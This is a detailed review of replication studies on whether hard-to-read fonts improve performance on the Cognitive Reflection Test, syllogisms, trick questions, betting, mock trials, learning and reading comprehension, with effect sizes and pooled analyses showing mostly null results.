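The closest thing to support came from the Technion, where participants reported their marks on Israel's Psychometric Entrance Test. The estimated interaction there was 0.005 of a correct answer per point (*p* = .14). Marks run from 200 to 800 with a standard deviation of about 100, so taken literally, the estimate means that a difference of one standard deviation in ability changes the effect of the font by half a question. Only about 240 people contributed to this estimate, and about 150 of them were the Technion sample in which the Thompson group first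 saw a benefit for the most able. The estimate is therefore largely the original observation combined with some other data. The Raven's analysis, which had over 20 times as many people, is a much better guide.

Another check uses only the test scores. If a hard-to-read font helps only people who would do well anyway, scores should be more spread out in the poor-print group. The variance was 1.45 with clear print and 1.44 with poor print. This check is fairly crude, because nobody can score above three and able people who improved would bunch together at the top, but a substantial benefit for part of the group should still have made some difference to the spread.

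Alter, Oppenheimer and Epley had said that extra thought helps only people who can make use of it. Meyer and colleagues agreed, and the most informative test of this proposal identified those people directly. In the Mechanical Turk experiment and one of the Yale experiments, participants submitted answers to the three problems. They then saw the problems again with a hint that 10 cents, 100 minutes and 24 days were all wrong, and could revise their answers. With this hint, 2,145 of 5,325 people got all three right.

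These 2,145 people could solve every problem on the test once hints made them doubt the intuitive wrong answer. If poor print works as a warning, it should have raised their scores before the hints, but they averaged 2.46 correct answers with clear print and 2.45 with poor print (*p* = .81).

Participants averaged nearly two and a half out of three, which still left room to improve. They missed a little more than half a question each, about 1,160 wrong answers in all, and corrected every one after the hint. According to the 2007 theory, a difficult font should prevent exactly these errors. If the font had even a quarter of the effect reported in the original experiment, a test on this group would have detected it 98 percent of the time. The result was the same among the roughly 660 participants who had never seen any of the problems, with averages of 2.27 for clear print and 2.22 for poor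 print.

The hint study also partly supports the ability proposal. About 60 percent of the participants could not solve all three problems even after reading that the tempting answers were wrong, so no typeface would have given them full marks. Alter, Oppenheimer and Epley had good reason to say that thinking longer does not always lead to better answers. But they used this point to explain why ordinary samples show no benefit, and the benefit is also missing among people who could have solved the problems by thinking longer.

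### Paper, screens, settings and earlier exposure

The experiments differed in other ways that might have mattered. Meyer and colleagues compared results by whether people read the problems on paper or on a screen, where they took part, and whether they said they had seen any of the problems before. The table gives the average number of correct answers out of three.

| Group | People | Clear print | Poor print | Cohen's *d* (95% interval) |
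|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | 1,489 | 1.73 | 1.75 | 0.01 (−0.09 to 0.11) |
| Screen | 5,878 | 1.35 | 1.34 | −0.01 (−0.06 to 0.04) |
| In public places | 718 | 1.91 | 2.00 | 0.09 (−0.06 to 0.23) |
| Online | 5,473 | 1.36 | 1.35 | 0.00 (−0.06 to 0.05) |
| In a laboratory | 1,176 | 1.46 | 1.37 | −0.07 (−0.19 to 0.04) |
| No earlier exposure reported | 3,998 | 1.17 | 1.17 | 0.00 (−0.06 to 0.06) |
| Had seen a problem before | 3,369 | 1.74 | 1.72 | −0.02 (−0.08 to 0.05) |

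By 2014 the CRT had become so popular that about half of the people the researchers asked had already seen at least one of the problems. This was a serious worry, because someone who remembers that the ball costs 5 cents isn't reasoning, whatever the font. A familiar problem also feels easier, though, so it might leave more room for a difficult font to disturb the reader's confidence. People who had seen the problems scored about half a question higher, but the font made no difference to their scores or to those of people who hadn't.

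The experiments in public places, which include the original, are the only group that visibly leans towards a benefit. At one stage their pooled *p* value was .11. The researchers then ran one more, offering 84 people around Yale three dollars each to fill in the sheet. The people with poor print scored lower, and the pooled *p* value rose to .23. This was a sensible way to follow up a promising subgroup, unlike collecting data until a result is significant.

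They also suggested how a hard-to-read font could appear to help in a public setting without changing anybody's thinking. A student stopped on the way to lunch can see three maths problems in faint grey type and decline to take part. If the least motivated people are the ones who decline, and more of them do so when the print is bad, those left in the bad-print group will be more motivated on average and will score higher. Random assignment prevents this bias only if people stay in the experiment after they see which version they have. The 2007 students were volunteers at a campus centre, so the problem could have arisen there. It is unlikely to explain the whole result, though, since more motivated students should have done better on the other two problems as well.

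In an experiment outside the pool, reported in *Generalizing screen inferiority*, Sidi, Ophir and Ackerman (2016) gave people the three problems on paper or on a screen, in clear or poor type. They had planned for about 100 participants, found no effects, and doubled the sample in case they had missed a weak one. The format made no difference overall. But when people also rated their confidence, poor type improved scores on the screen and lowered them on paper.

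That could mean that rating your confidence makes you attend to feelings of difficulty, which then work differently on paper and on screen. The researchers connect it with other evidence that people put in less effort on screens. If so, a difficult font might be useful on a screen in the special case where the reader also has to state how sure they are. But the Saskatchewan participants in the Thompson study worked on a computer and rated their confidence after every problem, and the ones with poor type scored lower. The reversal between paper and screen depends on a further condition, and no one had predicted it from the 2007 theory, so it needs a replication before anybody relies on it.

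### Problems without arithmetic

Another explanation for the null results was still open after 2015. The CRT is partly a maths test, and people who are weak with numbers may gain nothing from thinking longer. Raven's and SAT scores are only indirect evidence on this. In *Disfluent fonts do not help people to solve math and non-math problems*, Sirota, Theodoropoulou and Juanchich (2021) measured participants' numeracy and added problems that need no maths.

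Their verbal version of the CRT uses questions whose wording suggests a wrong answer. A well-known riddle works the same way: "Emily's father has three daughters. The first two are called April and May. What is the third one called?" June comes to mind at once, but the question already gives the answer, Emily. Anyone can get it on a second reading, so a wrong answer is unlikely to reflect a lack of skill. A font that makes people read more carefully is therefore most likely to help on problems like this.

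In the first experiment, with 310 people, the font did not affect performance on the numerical problems, whether or not participants were good with numbers, or on the verbal problems. In the second, with 311 people, Sirota's team instructed participants to pay attention to the verbal problems and reflect on them, and the share of correct answers rose substantially.

The second experiment makes the first one's null result far more convincing because it shows that something could change the scores. Extra care improves answers on these problems, so if the difficult font had made people more careful, their scores should have risen. Apparently it did not make them more careful, or not by enough to matter. The comparison has limits, since the font and the instruction were in separate experiments, and 310 people is too few to rule out a small benefit on verbal problems. People told to reflect can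 also guess that there is something to catch, which they would not guess from a font, and this is probably why the instruction works better.

The team also updated the pooled estimate for the mathematical problems to cover 18 results. The average Hedges' *g*, a version of Cohen's *d* corrected for small samples, was −0.01, with a 95 percent interval from −0.05 to 0.03. With a standard deviation of about 1.2 correct answers, the top of that interval corresponds to a gain in accuracy of roughly one percentage point per question.

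Sirota and colleagues also reported a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predicted the data. Unlike an ordinary significance test, it can measure support for the claim that there is no effect. The data were 151.6 times as likely if poor fonts have no effect on the CRT as they were if poor fonts help. Someone who began by thinking the two equally probable should end up more than 99 percent sure of no effect. The exact ratio depends on how large a benefit the second hypothesis assumes, and it would be lower if that benefit were tiny. But the 2007 paper did not claim a tiny benefit, and one would be of little use to anyone designing a form or an exam. Sirota and colleagues concluded that a difficult font does not activate analytic thinking. Scores alone cannot support that conclusion, because people did take slightly longer over the poor print in several of the earlier experiments.

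### Who cites which result

The replications have had a modest effect on what other writers cite. In April 2015, when the pooled analysis had just come out, Collins recorded 344 citations for the 2007 paper and 38 for the Thompson paper. In November 2025 the 2007 paper had 1,442 citations, the Thompson paper had 349, and the pooled analysis had 139.

The 2007 paper therefore gained about 1,100 citations in the decade after the pooled analysis appeared, about 100 a year, compared with fewer than 50 a year before. Some of these must come from authors who cite it to say that it failed to replicate, and others refer to its experiments on persuasion or frowning, which the CRT studies did not test. Academic publishing has also grown, so most papers of that age collect citations faster than they used to. Still, if everyone who cited the CRT result also cited the evidence against it, the pooled analysis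 would have far more than 139 citations. It has fewer than a tenth as many as the 2007 paper, though it combines the data from that paper's 40 CRT participants with data from 7,327 other people.

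## Syllogisms, trick questions, bets and opinions in hard-to-read type

Hard-to-read type doesn't raise scores on the CRT, and it didn't help with verbal riddles either. Researchers have also tried it on logic problems, trick questions, football bets, and opinions about politics and crime.

### Logic and belief

Belief bias leads people to accept a bad argument when its conclusion is believable, as with the roses and flowers, and to reject a good argument when its conclusion is unbelievable. Take this syllogism: all mammals can walk, whales are mammals, therefore whales can walk. The task is to judge whether the conclusion follows if both premises are assumed true. It does, so the argument is valid, and the conclusion is false only because the first premise is false. Someone who rejects the argument because whales can't walk has judged the conclusion instead of the reasoning.

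Experimenters measure belief bias with four kinds of problem, combining valid and invalid arguments with believable and unbelievable conclusions. Suppose someone judges 16 of each kind and accepts 14 of the valid believable ones, 10 of the valid unbelievable ones, 9 of the invalid believable ones and 3 of the invalid unbelievable ones. They accept 24 of the 32 valid arguments and 12 of the 32 invalid ones, so they have some grasp of the logic. But they also accept 23 of the 32 arguments with believable conclusions and only 13 of the 32 with unbelievable ones, although believability has nothing to do with validity. A font that prompted analytic thinking should make people better at telling valid arguments from invalid ones, less swayed by belief, or both.

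The 2007 paper, with 41 students, reported a benefit on two of its six syllogisms. In *Many Labs 2*, Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018) tried to replicate this result and 27 other published findings. They fixed their methods and had other researchers review them before collecting any data. The 15,305 participants came from 125 samples in 36 countries and territories, and each did about half of the tasks in roughly half an hour.

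The syllogisms appeared in the same two typefaces as at Princeton, but on screens instead of paper. In each sample, Klein and colleagues left out any syllogism that fewer than 25 percent or more than 75 percent of people solved. The original authors advised them to base the main comparison on English-speaking samples tested in laboratories, because people at home could enlarge the text and a translated version might need a different typeface. The 2,580 people in those samples solved an average of 1.13 syllogisms in clear print and 1.10 in grey italics, a *d* of −0.03, compared with a *d* of 0.63 in 2007.

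The published 95 percent interval for this result, from −0.08 to 0.01, seems to be for the full sample of 6,935 people, where *d* was also −0.03. With 2,580 people the interval should be wider, from about −0.11 to 0.05. Both intervals are consistent with at most a trivial benefit.

Klein and colleagues also ran the comparison on just the two syllogisms that the 2007 paper counted, which helps to answer the argument that replications use people who find the problems too hard. In the English-speaking laboratory samples, people with clear print got 42 percent of these right, almost exactly the share at Princeton, so they had as much room to improve. People with grey italics got 40 percent right, compared with 64 percent at Princeton. In the full sample, the grey-print group did about two percentage points worse on these two problems. That difference is just significant (*p* = .039), but it is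 tiny and one of several comparisons, so I would read it as no effect rather than harm.

Under the same conditions, 15 of the 28 findings reappeared, although the median *d* fell from 0.60 in the original studies to 0.15. The results varied very little with the order of the tasks or between laboratory and online participants. This weighs against the objection that a subtle effect could get lost in a long batch of online tasks.

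Psychologists had expected the syllogism result not to replicate, though without much confidence. In *Predicting replication outcomes in the Many Labs 2 study* (Forsell, 2019), researchers forecast 24 of the replications in a survey and in a prediction market, where people trade bets and the price serves as an estimate of the probability. A replication was successful if the effect went in the original direction with a *p* value below .001. Collins reports that the syllogism experiment's estimated chance of success was 42 percent in the survey and 32 percent in the market. The market's forecasts were correct for 75 percent of the replications.

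In *Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning*, Trippas, Handley and Verde (2014) tested far fewer people on many more problems. They gave 76 psychology students at Plymouth University 64 syllogisms each, with equal numbers of the four kinds. Half of the students read them in bold black Courier, and half in pale grey italic Brush Script, which imitates handwriting. After each answer the students rated their confidence. The ratings let the researchers measure separately how well students told valid arguments from invalid ones and how readily they answered "valid", which a percentage of right answers can mix together.

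The accuracy measure is roughly the chance that a student rates a valid argument above an invalid one, so guessing gives 50 percent. Students scored 74 percent with the clear font and 64 percent with the script. The data were 3.3 times as likely if the font affects accuracy as if it doesn't, and 15 times as likely once the analysis allowed for differences in ability. The font had no detectable effect on how strongly belief swayed the students' answers.

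Accuracy was lower with the poor font in both the more able and the less able half of the students. With the clear font, the more able students did better on arguments with unbelievable conclusions than on arguments with believable ones, apparently because an unbelievable conclusion made them look harder for a flaw. With the script font, this advantage disappeared. Trippas and colleagues suggest that the effort of reading uses up resources that careful reasoning needs, and note that time pressure had a similar effect in their earlier work. If so, the font removed the kind of scrutiny that the 2007 theory says it should produce. The study had 76 people, so the size of the loss in accuracy is uncertain. The much larger study by Klein and colleagues found almost no loss, perhaps because reading a few syllogisms in bad type is less tiring than reading 64.

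Among the other attempts, Meyer and colleagues list one success, by Caren Rotello and Evan Heit in 2009, and four failures, including the Plymouth experiment and a set of unpublished data from 2011. With Klein and colleagues' later replication, five of the six attempts have failed, and the largest of them is by far the most precise.

### How many animals did Moses take on the ark?

Most people asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" answer two, although they know the ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion. Like the riddle about Emily's father, the question needs only careful reading if the person knows the story.

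Song and Schwarz (2008), in *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, gave 32 students two trivia questions in either black Arial or grey Brush Script. They warned the students that some questions might be faulty, such as why President Gerald Ford was forced to resign (he wasn't), and told them to answer those with "can't say". The first question was an ordinary one about which country is famous for cuckoo clocks, chocolate, banks and pocket knives. The second was the Moses question.

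With the clear font, 15 of 17 students (88 percent) answered "two", compared with 8 of 15 (53 percent) with the script font. But the script font also made students worse at the ordinary question, lowering the proportion who correctly answered Switzerland from 88 to 53 percent.

A second experiment, with 60 students, replaced the Moses question with one about what swallowed Joshua in the Bible. (The man swallowed was Jonah.) In the clear font, 47 percent answered "fish" or "whale", compared with 23 percent in the script. Students again did slightly worse on the Switzerland question in the script font, though this time the difference could easily be chance.

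Song and Schwarz argued that difficult reading makes a question seem less familiar, so people trust their first answer less. This helps when the first answer is wrong and hurts when it is right. The harm also lets them answer the objection that a bad font merely makes people read more attentively, because closer attention should not make people worse at the question whose answer is Switzerland.

Adding up the correct answers to both questions shows how little the students gained overall:

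| Group | Spotted the faulty question | Answered Switzerland | Correct in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moses, clear font | 1 of 17 | 15 of 17 | 16 of 34 (47%) |
| Moses, script font | 6 of 15 | 8 of 15 | 14 of 30 (47%) |
| Joshua, clear font | 7 of 30 | 19 of 30 | 26 of 60 (43%) |
| Joshua, script font | 12 of 30 | 15 of 30 | 27 of 60 (45%) |

The script font changed which questions students got right but hardly changed how many. If that pattern is real, a hard-to-read font helps only where first answers are wrong more often than right. Most everyday reading isn't like that, and someone choosing a font usually doesn't know which answers will be wrong. But the groups were very small, and the students with the script font may have done worse on the Switzerland question because they happened to know less.

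Meyer and colleagues tried the Moses question on a much larger group, including it in a packet of surveys for 539 people waiting to watch the Fourth of July fireworks in Boston in 2012. With the clear font 69 percent answered "two", and with the poor font 66 percent did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The share who answered "zero", a defensible answer, was 17 percent with the clear font and 16 percent with the poor one.

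Unlike Song and Schwarz, they didn't warn anyone that a question might be faulty, which could matter a good deal. Someone who expects a faulty question can take the feeling of difficulty as a hint that this is the one, and has been given a way to say so. A person waiting for fireworks doesn't expect a faulty question, and may think "two" is a helpful answer to what the questioner obviously meant.

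Allen, Kwon and colleagues (2024) kept the warning in a small replication and got a result in the same direction. For *Replication of Fluency and the detection of misleading questions*, a class project at the University of California, San Diego, they recruited 52 people online and excluded one who didn't know the Noah story. In Arial, 23 of 25 people (92 percent) answered "two", compared with 18 of 26 (69 percent) in Brush Script. Their test gave a *p* value of .04. An exact test, which suits small groups better, gives about .08, and about .05 for the original Moses result. They had registered their plan beforehand but had to adjust it afterwards to handle unexpected answers. Their analysis covers only the Moses question, so it can't show whether the script font also made people worse at the ordinary one.

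In the three experiments that gave a warning, 52 of 72 people (72 percent) fell for the trick question in the clear font, compared with 33 of 71 (46 percent) in the script font. This is the most consistent evidence in this section that hard-to-read type helps, but it comes from 143 people and two trick questions, and everyone was warned. Testing whether the benefit depends on the warning would take an experiment with several hundred people, half of them warned.

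### Betting on the favourite

In American football, bookmakers use a point spread to make a bet on a lopsided game fair. If the Broncos are favoured over the Chargers by eight points, a bet on the Broncos pays only if they win by more than eight. Favourites cover the spread no more often than underdogs do, according to a 2004 paper by the economist Steven Levitt, but most gamblers still bet on favourites. Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson suggested in 2006 that bettors, without noticing, answer the easier question of which team will win. In their paper's thirteenth experiment, printing the question in a hard-to-read font made people less likely to back the favourite.

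Meyer and colleagues repeated this in 20 experiments with about 12,400 online workers, before the Thursday night games in the first 13 weeks of the 2014 season. Overall, 61.5 percent backed the favourite with the clear font and 60.0 percent did with the poor one (*p* = .073). None of the 20 experiments showed a significant difference by itself. The effect also depended on the wording of the question:

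| Question | People | Backed favourite, clear font | Backed favourite, poor font | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would you bet on the favourite? | 5,971 | 61.4% | 58.8% | .04 |
| Would you bet on the underdog? | 1,365 | 47.0% | 45.4% | .56 |
| Which team would you bet on? | 5,083 | 65.5% | 65.4% | .90 |

If a poor font made people notice that they had confused winning with covering the spread, it should help at least as much when the question names both teams. It made no difference there. (For the underdog question, the table counts people who refused the bet as backing the favourite.)

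The small effect that remains may have causes other than harder thinking. Some people may answer at random when a question is hard to read, which would move a figure of 61 percent towards 50. On the underdog question, random answers would have moved the figure up from 47 percent, but it went down slightly. That change is well within chance, so it doesn't rule out random answers. Meyer and colleagues also found that slower responses accounted for about 0.4 of the 1.5 percentage points, which fits the idea that the font prompted reflection. But people who take longer may differ from others in ways unrelated to the font.

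Even a large effect on these bets would not show better judgement. If favourites and underdogs cover the spread equally often, someone who switches from the favourite to the underdog has the same chance of winning. The experiments show whether a font changes a common tendency, which is weaker evidence of harder thinking than more right answers would be.

Two other lines of work on biased judgements are somewhat more favourable to the disfluency effect. Korn, Ries and colleagues studied the framing effect, in which people choose differently depending on whether the same outcome is presented as a gain or a loss. A hard-to-read font had no reliable effect in a laboratory study of 158 people or an online study of 271, but it reduced the framing effect in a preregistered online study of 732.

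Díaz-Lago and Matute (2019), in *A hard to read font reduces the causality bias*, used a task that tends to create an illusion of cause and effect, such as the belief that a medicine works when patients recover just as often without it. People who read the task in an easy font strongly overestimated the connection, and a hard-to-read font reduced the error. This result is more interesting than the betting one because the task has a correct answer. It needs a replication because small positive results on the CRT and on syllogisms also looked convincing before anybody repeated them.

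### Political arguments and mock trials

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for and accept whatever supports one's existing view. Hernandez (2013) tested whether hard-to-read type weakens it in *Disfluency disrupts the confirmation bias*, a master's thesis at the University of Illinois. One study looked at political views that people already held, and the other at an impression that the experimenters had just created. The thesis led to a journal article that Hernandez wrote with the psychologist Jesse Preston.

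In the political study, liberals and conservatives read an argument about capital punishment. According to the University of Illinois press release for the article, *Difficult-to-read font reduces political polarity, study finds*, those who read it in an easy font had views much further apart afterwards than those who read it in a difficult one. In the other study, people read documents praising or criticising the defendant in a mock trial, then a rather thin summary of the evidence. When the summary was easy to read, those who had read the criticism were much more likely to convict. When it was hard to read, people who liked the defendant gave more guilty verdicts and people who disliked the defendant gave fewer, which brought the two groups closer together.

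Preston thought people had engaged critically with both sides and become more sceptical of their own. The results fit this, but verdicts would also look more moderate if readers had simply become less decided. Suppose 70 percent of the people with a bad impression would convict and 30 percent of those with a good one. If a fifth of each group found the summary too tiresome and picked a verdict at random, the figures would be 66 and 34 percent, although nobody had thought harder. To tell the two explanations apart, one would need a case in which the evidence clearly favours one side. Careful readers should then move towards the right verdict, including those who started on the wrong side, while careless ones would still drift towards the middle.

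The only known attempt to replicate the mock trial failed. In *The Effect of Confirmation Bias and Perceptual Disfluency on Juror Decision-Making* (2022), a doctoral dissertation at the University of Notre Dame, people acted as jurors after reading material meant to bias them for or against the defendant. Hard-to-read type did not reduce the effect of that bias on their decisions. The verdicts were not an ideal test, because they followed people's existing attitudes to the criminal justice system and not the intended bias. But the bias did affect the length of the sentences people suggested, so hard-to-read type could have reduced its effect there. The political study doesn't seem to have a published replication.

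The 2007 persuasion experiment, in which people read a review of an MP3 player in poor lettering, also appears to have no published direct replication. After almost two decades, it rests on the original sample. FORRT's *Overcoming intuition*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists only the failed syllogism replication by Klein and colleagues for the whole 2007 paper, though the atlas is incomplete, since it leaves out the pooled CRT analysis.

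These experiments are the closest to judging a debate, but they are weak evidence. The effects on political opinions and persuasion each come from a single research team, and the one known attempt to repeat the mock-trial effect failed. The political argument, the mock trial and the review also had no right answer to check people's opinions against. Syllogisms have right answers and also require people to judge whether an argument supports its conclusion, but in the largest experiment on them, with nearly 7,000 people, the hard-to-read font didn't help.

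## Longer texts and testimony: memory, comprehension, motivation and belief

The puzzles in the earlier experiments each take about a minute. Students and jurors have to take in far more, remember it, and decide how much of it to believe. A hard-to-read font might help them do this even though it doesn't help people solve problems. Meyer and colleagues speculated that reading words more slowly might make them easier to remember.

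### Difficulties that help people learn

Some ways of making study harder do improve memory. People who fill in the missing letters in "bread : b_tt_r" remember the pair better than people who read it complete. Reading words aloud also helps, as does waiting a while before reviewing the material. The psychologist Robert Bjork called such obstacles desirable difficulties. They make learners do something useful with the material, such as retrieving a word from memory, even though they look like poor ways to study.

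In *Fortune Favors the Bold (and the Italicized)* (2010), Oppenheimer, Diemand-Yauman and Vaughan proposed adding hard-to-read fonts to the list. They published a journal version in 2011. Oppenheimer had also worked on the 2007 experiments, and the reasoning was similar. If difficulty makes people think more deeply, it should also make them remember more.

In their laboratory experiment, 28 people had 90 seconds to learn seven facts about each of three invented species of alien, such as that the pangerish is ten feet tall. Some read the facts in black 16-point Arial and others in grey 12-point Comic Sans or Bodoni. After 15 minutes of unrelated tasks, each person answered seven questions. The Arial group got 72.8 percent right and the grey-font group 86.5 percent, a difference of about one question in seven. Everyone had the same study time, so longer study can't explain the difference. The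 gap is about 0.9 standard deviations, but the experiment, like the 2007 CRT experiment, was too small to detect anything but a large effect.

The classroom experiment had 222 pupils aged 15 to 18 at a public high school in Ohio. The researchers chose six courses in which one teacher taught at least two separate groups of pupils, and randomly chose which groups would get handouts and slides in a hard-to-read font. Where no electronic copy existed, they moved the page up and down on the photocopier to blur the copy. They collected the results of the ordinary class tests. The table gives the average scores in standard deviations above or below the mean.

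| Course | Ordinary materials | Hard-to-read materials | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP English | −0.06 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| Honors English | −0.18 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Honors physics | −0.25 | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| Regular physics | −1.13 | 0.42 | 1.55 |
| Honors history | −0.18 | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| Honors chemistry | 0.02 | −0.02 | −0.04 |

Five of the six gaps favour the awkward fonts, and the published test gives a *p* value below .001. The researchers assigned whole sections, but that test treats the 222 pupils as if each had been assigned separately. Pupils in the same section share lessons, a timetable slot and often friends, so their scores tend to be similar. If each course counts as a single comparison, the average gap is still 0.46, but the *p* value is about .10.

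The regular physics course also has a gap of about one and a half standard deviations, more than three times as large as any other. A typeface is unlikely to have had that large an effect, so one physics section was probably stronger than the other to begin with. Without this course, the average gap falls to about 0.24. The teachers could also see which sections had the hard-to-read handouts, and one refused to use Haettenschweiler, a heavy, tightly packed typeface.

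The researchers themselves acknowledged that pupils might get used to the fonts. They also noted that the fonts could put pupils off the subject, because people generally like hard-to-read material less, and that less motivated pupils at a less successful school might give up.

### Pooling the studies of memory

French and colleagues (2013) had 275 pupils read about an invented star. About 35 minutes later, those who had read in Monotype Corsiva, an italic script, remembered more than those who had read in Arial. But three teams that reused the alien facts found no difference.

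Xie, Zhou and Liu (2018), in *Null Effects of Perceptual Disfluency on Learning Outcomes*, combined 25 articles with 3,135 participants. They included only studies in which people learned from written or spoken texts, because learning lists of single words is a poor model of classroom learning. They looked at how much people remembered, how well they could apply it to new problems (transfer), how much they predicted they would remember, and how long they studied when they could choose.

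| Outcome | Results pooled | People | Cohen's *d* (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 39 | 3,135 | −0.01 (−0.13 to 0.11) |
| Transfer | 8 | 939 | 0.03 (−0.19 to 0.24) |
| Predicted learning | 8 | 901 | −0.43 (−0.65 to −0.20) |
| Study time | 9 | 689 | 0.52 (0.27 to 0.76) |

People given hard-to-read material expected to remember less and spent longer on it, but remembered about as much as everyone else. Their lower confidence and slower pace fit the early steps of the 2007 explanation fairly well. The extra time did not improve their memory, perhaps because they spent much of it making out the letters.

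The null result is also a problem for the main rival account, cognitive load theory, which predicts that hard-to-read fonts should make people remember less. The theory holds that working memory is limited, so effort spent on bad presentation leaves less for learning. Xie and colleagues suggest that readers may compensate by taking longer, or that the added load may be too small to matter.

The results for recall vary much more than chance would predict, unlike the results on the CRT. Xie and colleagues estimate that about two thirds of the variation reflects real differences between studies. Hard-to-read fonts may therefore help recall in some settings and hurt it in others, with an average effect near zero. They tested whether 13 features of the studies explained the differences, including the subject matter, whether people read on paper or a screen, and whether they expected a test, and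 none did.

The recall figure is also less secure than it looks. Researchers who rechecked it found coding errors, including two studies entered in the wrong direction. One error favoured the awkward fonts and the other counted against them, so they partly cancel. The researchers could not reproduce some other recall figures, but the transfer result held up well. *Does Harder-to-Read mean Better-to-Learn?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2016), an earlier pooled analysis, had found that hard-to-read material made learning worse, with a *d* of −0.36. Neither analysis found a benefit, but the change from −0.36 to about zero in two years suggests that the average depends a good deal on which studies are included.

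### Sans Forgetica

Perhaps a font would work if it were neither too easy nor too hard to read. In 2018 a team at RMIT University in Australia released Sans Forgetica, a typeface designed to have that intermediate difficulty. Its letters slant backwards and have gaps, so the reader has to complete the shapes. The font won a design award, and the *Guardian*, the BBC and the American broadcaster NPR covered it, although the team had not published its evidence in a peer-reviewed journal.

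The evidence for Sans Forgetica was weaker than its publicity suggested. *Disfluent Difficulties Are Not Desirable Difficulties* (Taylor, Sanson and colleagues, 2020) reports that the designers first showed 96 students pairs of words in an ordinary font and three awkward ones. Students remembered 68 percent of the pairs in the ordinary font, 69 percent in the font that became Sans Forgetica, and 61 percent in each of the other two. In that experiment, Sans Forgetica was the least harmful of the three awkward fonts and about as good as normal type. In a later online experiment with 303 students, the designers reported that people remembered 57 percent of the information from passages in Sans Forgetica and 50 percent from passages in Arial.

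Taylor and colleagues ran four experiments with a total of 882 people. In the first, people rated Sans Forgetica harder to read than Arial (3.04 versus 2.32 on a scale from 1 to 7), so the font feels difficult, but only moderately. The other three experiments tested memory.

In one experiment, 156 people saw word pairs for a tenth of a second each, and remembered 40 percent of those in Sans Forgetica and 51 percent of those in Arial. They may not have had time to read Sans Forgetica's broken letters, so in the next experiment, 300 people read five passages of about 300 words at their own pace, with some paragraphs in each font. They correctly answered 75 percent of the factual questions about the Sans Forgetica paragraphs and 73 percent of those about the Arial paragraphs.

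The last experiment, which was preregistered, asked questions that required connecting ideas from different sentences, such as how gas exchange works in the lungs. If the font made people think more deeply, it should have helped most here. The 275 participants scored 37.6 percent on material in Sans Forgetica and 37.1 percent in Arial. The 95 percent interval for the difference runs from 1.5 points worse to 2.7 points better for Sans Forgetica. In both passage experiments, the researchers could rule out a difference of five points, which they had chosen as the smallest that would matter to a student.

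These tests came within minutes of reading, but the benefits of some desirable difficulties appear only after days or weeks. A 2017 study of other hard-to-read fonts found no immediate benefit but a clear one two weeks later. That result is probably the best remaining reason to think a font could help students, but nobody seems to have established whether it is reliable.

### Blurred words and surprise tests

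Hard-to-read print helps memory fairly consistently in one setting, when people read single words that are heavily blurred. In *A Distributional Response Time Analysis of the Perceptual Disfluency Effect*, Geller, Gomez and colleagues (2025) showed people single words that were clear, slightly blurred or heavily blurred. In two experiments with 216 students each, participants decided whether each string of letters was a real word, then took an unannounced memory test. They recognised the heavily blurred words better than the others, while slight blur made no reliable difference.

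The researchers also looked at how the response times changed. An average can rise by a tenth of a second because every response takes a tenth of a second longer, or because one response in ten takes a full second longer. The first pattern suggests that the blur slows an early step in reading every word, such as making out the letters. The second suggests that people sometimes stop for an extra check. To separate the two, the researchers modeled response times as a bell curve with a long slow tail. Heavy blur moved the whole curve by about a tenth of a second and stretched the tail. Slight blur moved the curve by less than two hundredths of a second and left the tail unchanged.

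This pattern doesn't fit the 2007 theory well. If the feeling of difficulty were what mattered, both heavy and slight blur should have lengthened the tail and improved memory. The researchers instead favour the explanation that blur helps only when it makes people work harder at several stages, including working out what the word means, and when they have attention to spare. A third experiment with 432 people supports the point about attention. Heavy blur helped people remember common words but not rare ones, which already take more effort to recognise.

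The benefit is very small, about 0.1 on *d′*, a standard measure of how well people tell studied words from new ones. For someone with a *d′* of 1, that would raise accuracy from about 69 to 71 percent. Geller and colleagues describe many of the differences as negligible for practical purposes.

Earlier work found that the benefit also shrinks or disappears when people expect a test, probably because they are already reading every word carefully. Students before an exam and jurors during a trial know they will have to answer a question, and they have to understand connected arguments, not lists of nouns.

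### Reading a whole article

A font could also help by reducing mind-wandering. Faber and colleagues reported in 2017 that people's minds wandered less often when they read a 1,491-word text online in grey Comic Sans than when they read it in black Arial. However, the Comic Sans readers did not understand the text better or rate it as harder to read.

Tietz, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Demotivated, but still attentive*, tried to repeat the finding in a laboratory at Heidelberg University and added a font that was much harder to read. They expected a little difficulty to reduce mind wandering and a lot of difficulty to increase it. The 151 participants, nearly all students, read a German scientific article of 2,780 words about evolution, one sentence at a time. About a third read it in black 20-point Arial, a third in grey italic Comic Sans at 16 points, and a third in grey italic Edwardian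 Script, an ornate font that imitates handwriting.

The computer interrupted participants 14 times with questions about whether their minds had just been wandering and how motivated they were. Afterwards they took a comprehension test of 18 four-option questions.

| Measure | Arial | Comic Sans | Edwardian Script |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The presentation made it difficult to read" (1 to 6) | 2.7 | 3.5 | 5.8 |
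| Mind wandering when asked | 33% | 35% | 37% |
| Comprehension questions correct | 56% | 52% | 50% |
| Motivation while reading (1 to 6) | 4.3 | 3.9 | 3.6 |

The fonts clearly felt different, so the experiment created the intended difficulty. Mind wandering did not differ reliably between the groups, and the data were about 18 times as likely if font has no effect on mind wandering as if it has one. The small differences were in the opposite direction to what Faber and colleagues found.

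Comprehension did not differ reliably either, and the data favoured no effect by about 7 to 1. But scores fell with each harder font, and the Edwardian Script group got about one question fewer right than the Arial group. The published interval for that difference ranges from a loss of well over ten percentage points to a gain of less than one. The study is therefore much better evidence that a hard-to-read font does not help comprehension than that it does no harm.

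Motivation fell steadily as the font became harder to read, and this was the only effect the study firmly established. Readers of both of the harder fonts also found the article less interesting afterwards and thought reading it less worthwhile, though the content was identical. The Edwardian Script group reported putting in the most effort but understood the article no better.

Tietz and colleagues suggest that their sample may explain why they did not reproduce the result of Faber and colleagues, who recruited paid online workers. Those workers may be more easily distracted than students in a laboratory, so there may have been more mind wandering for a font to prevent. Faber and colleagues also used an easier text. Both explanations are possible, but neither has been tested. In a related study from Heidelberg, visual noise behind a text made readers' minds wander more and worsened their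 comprehension.

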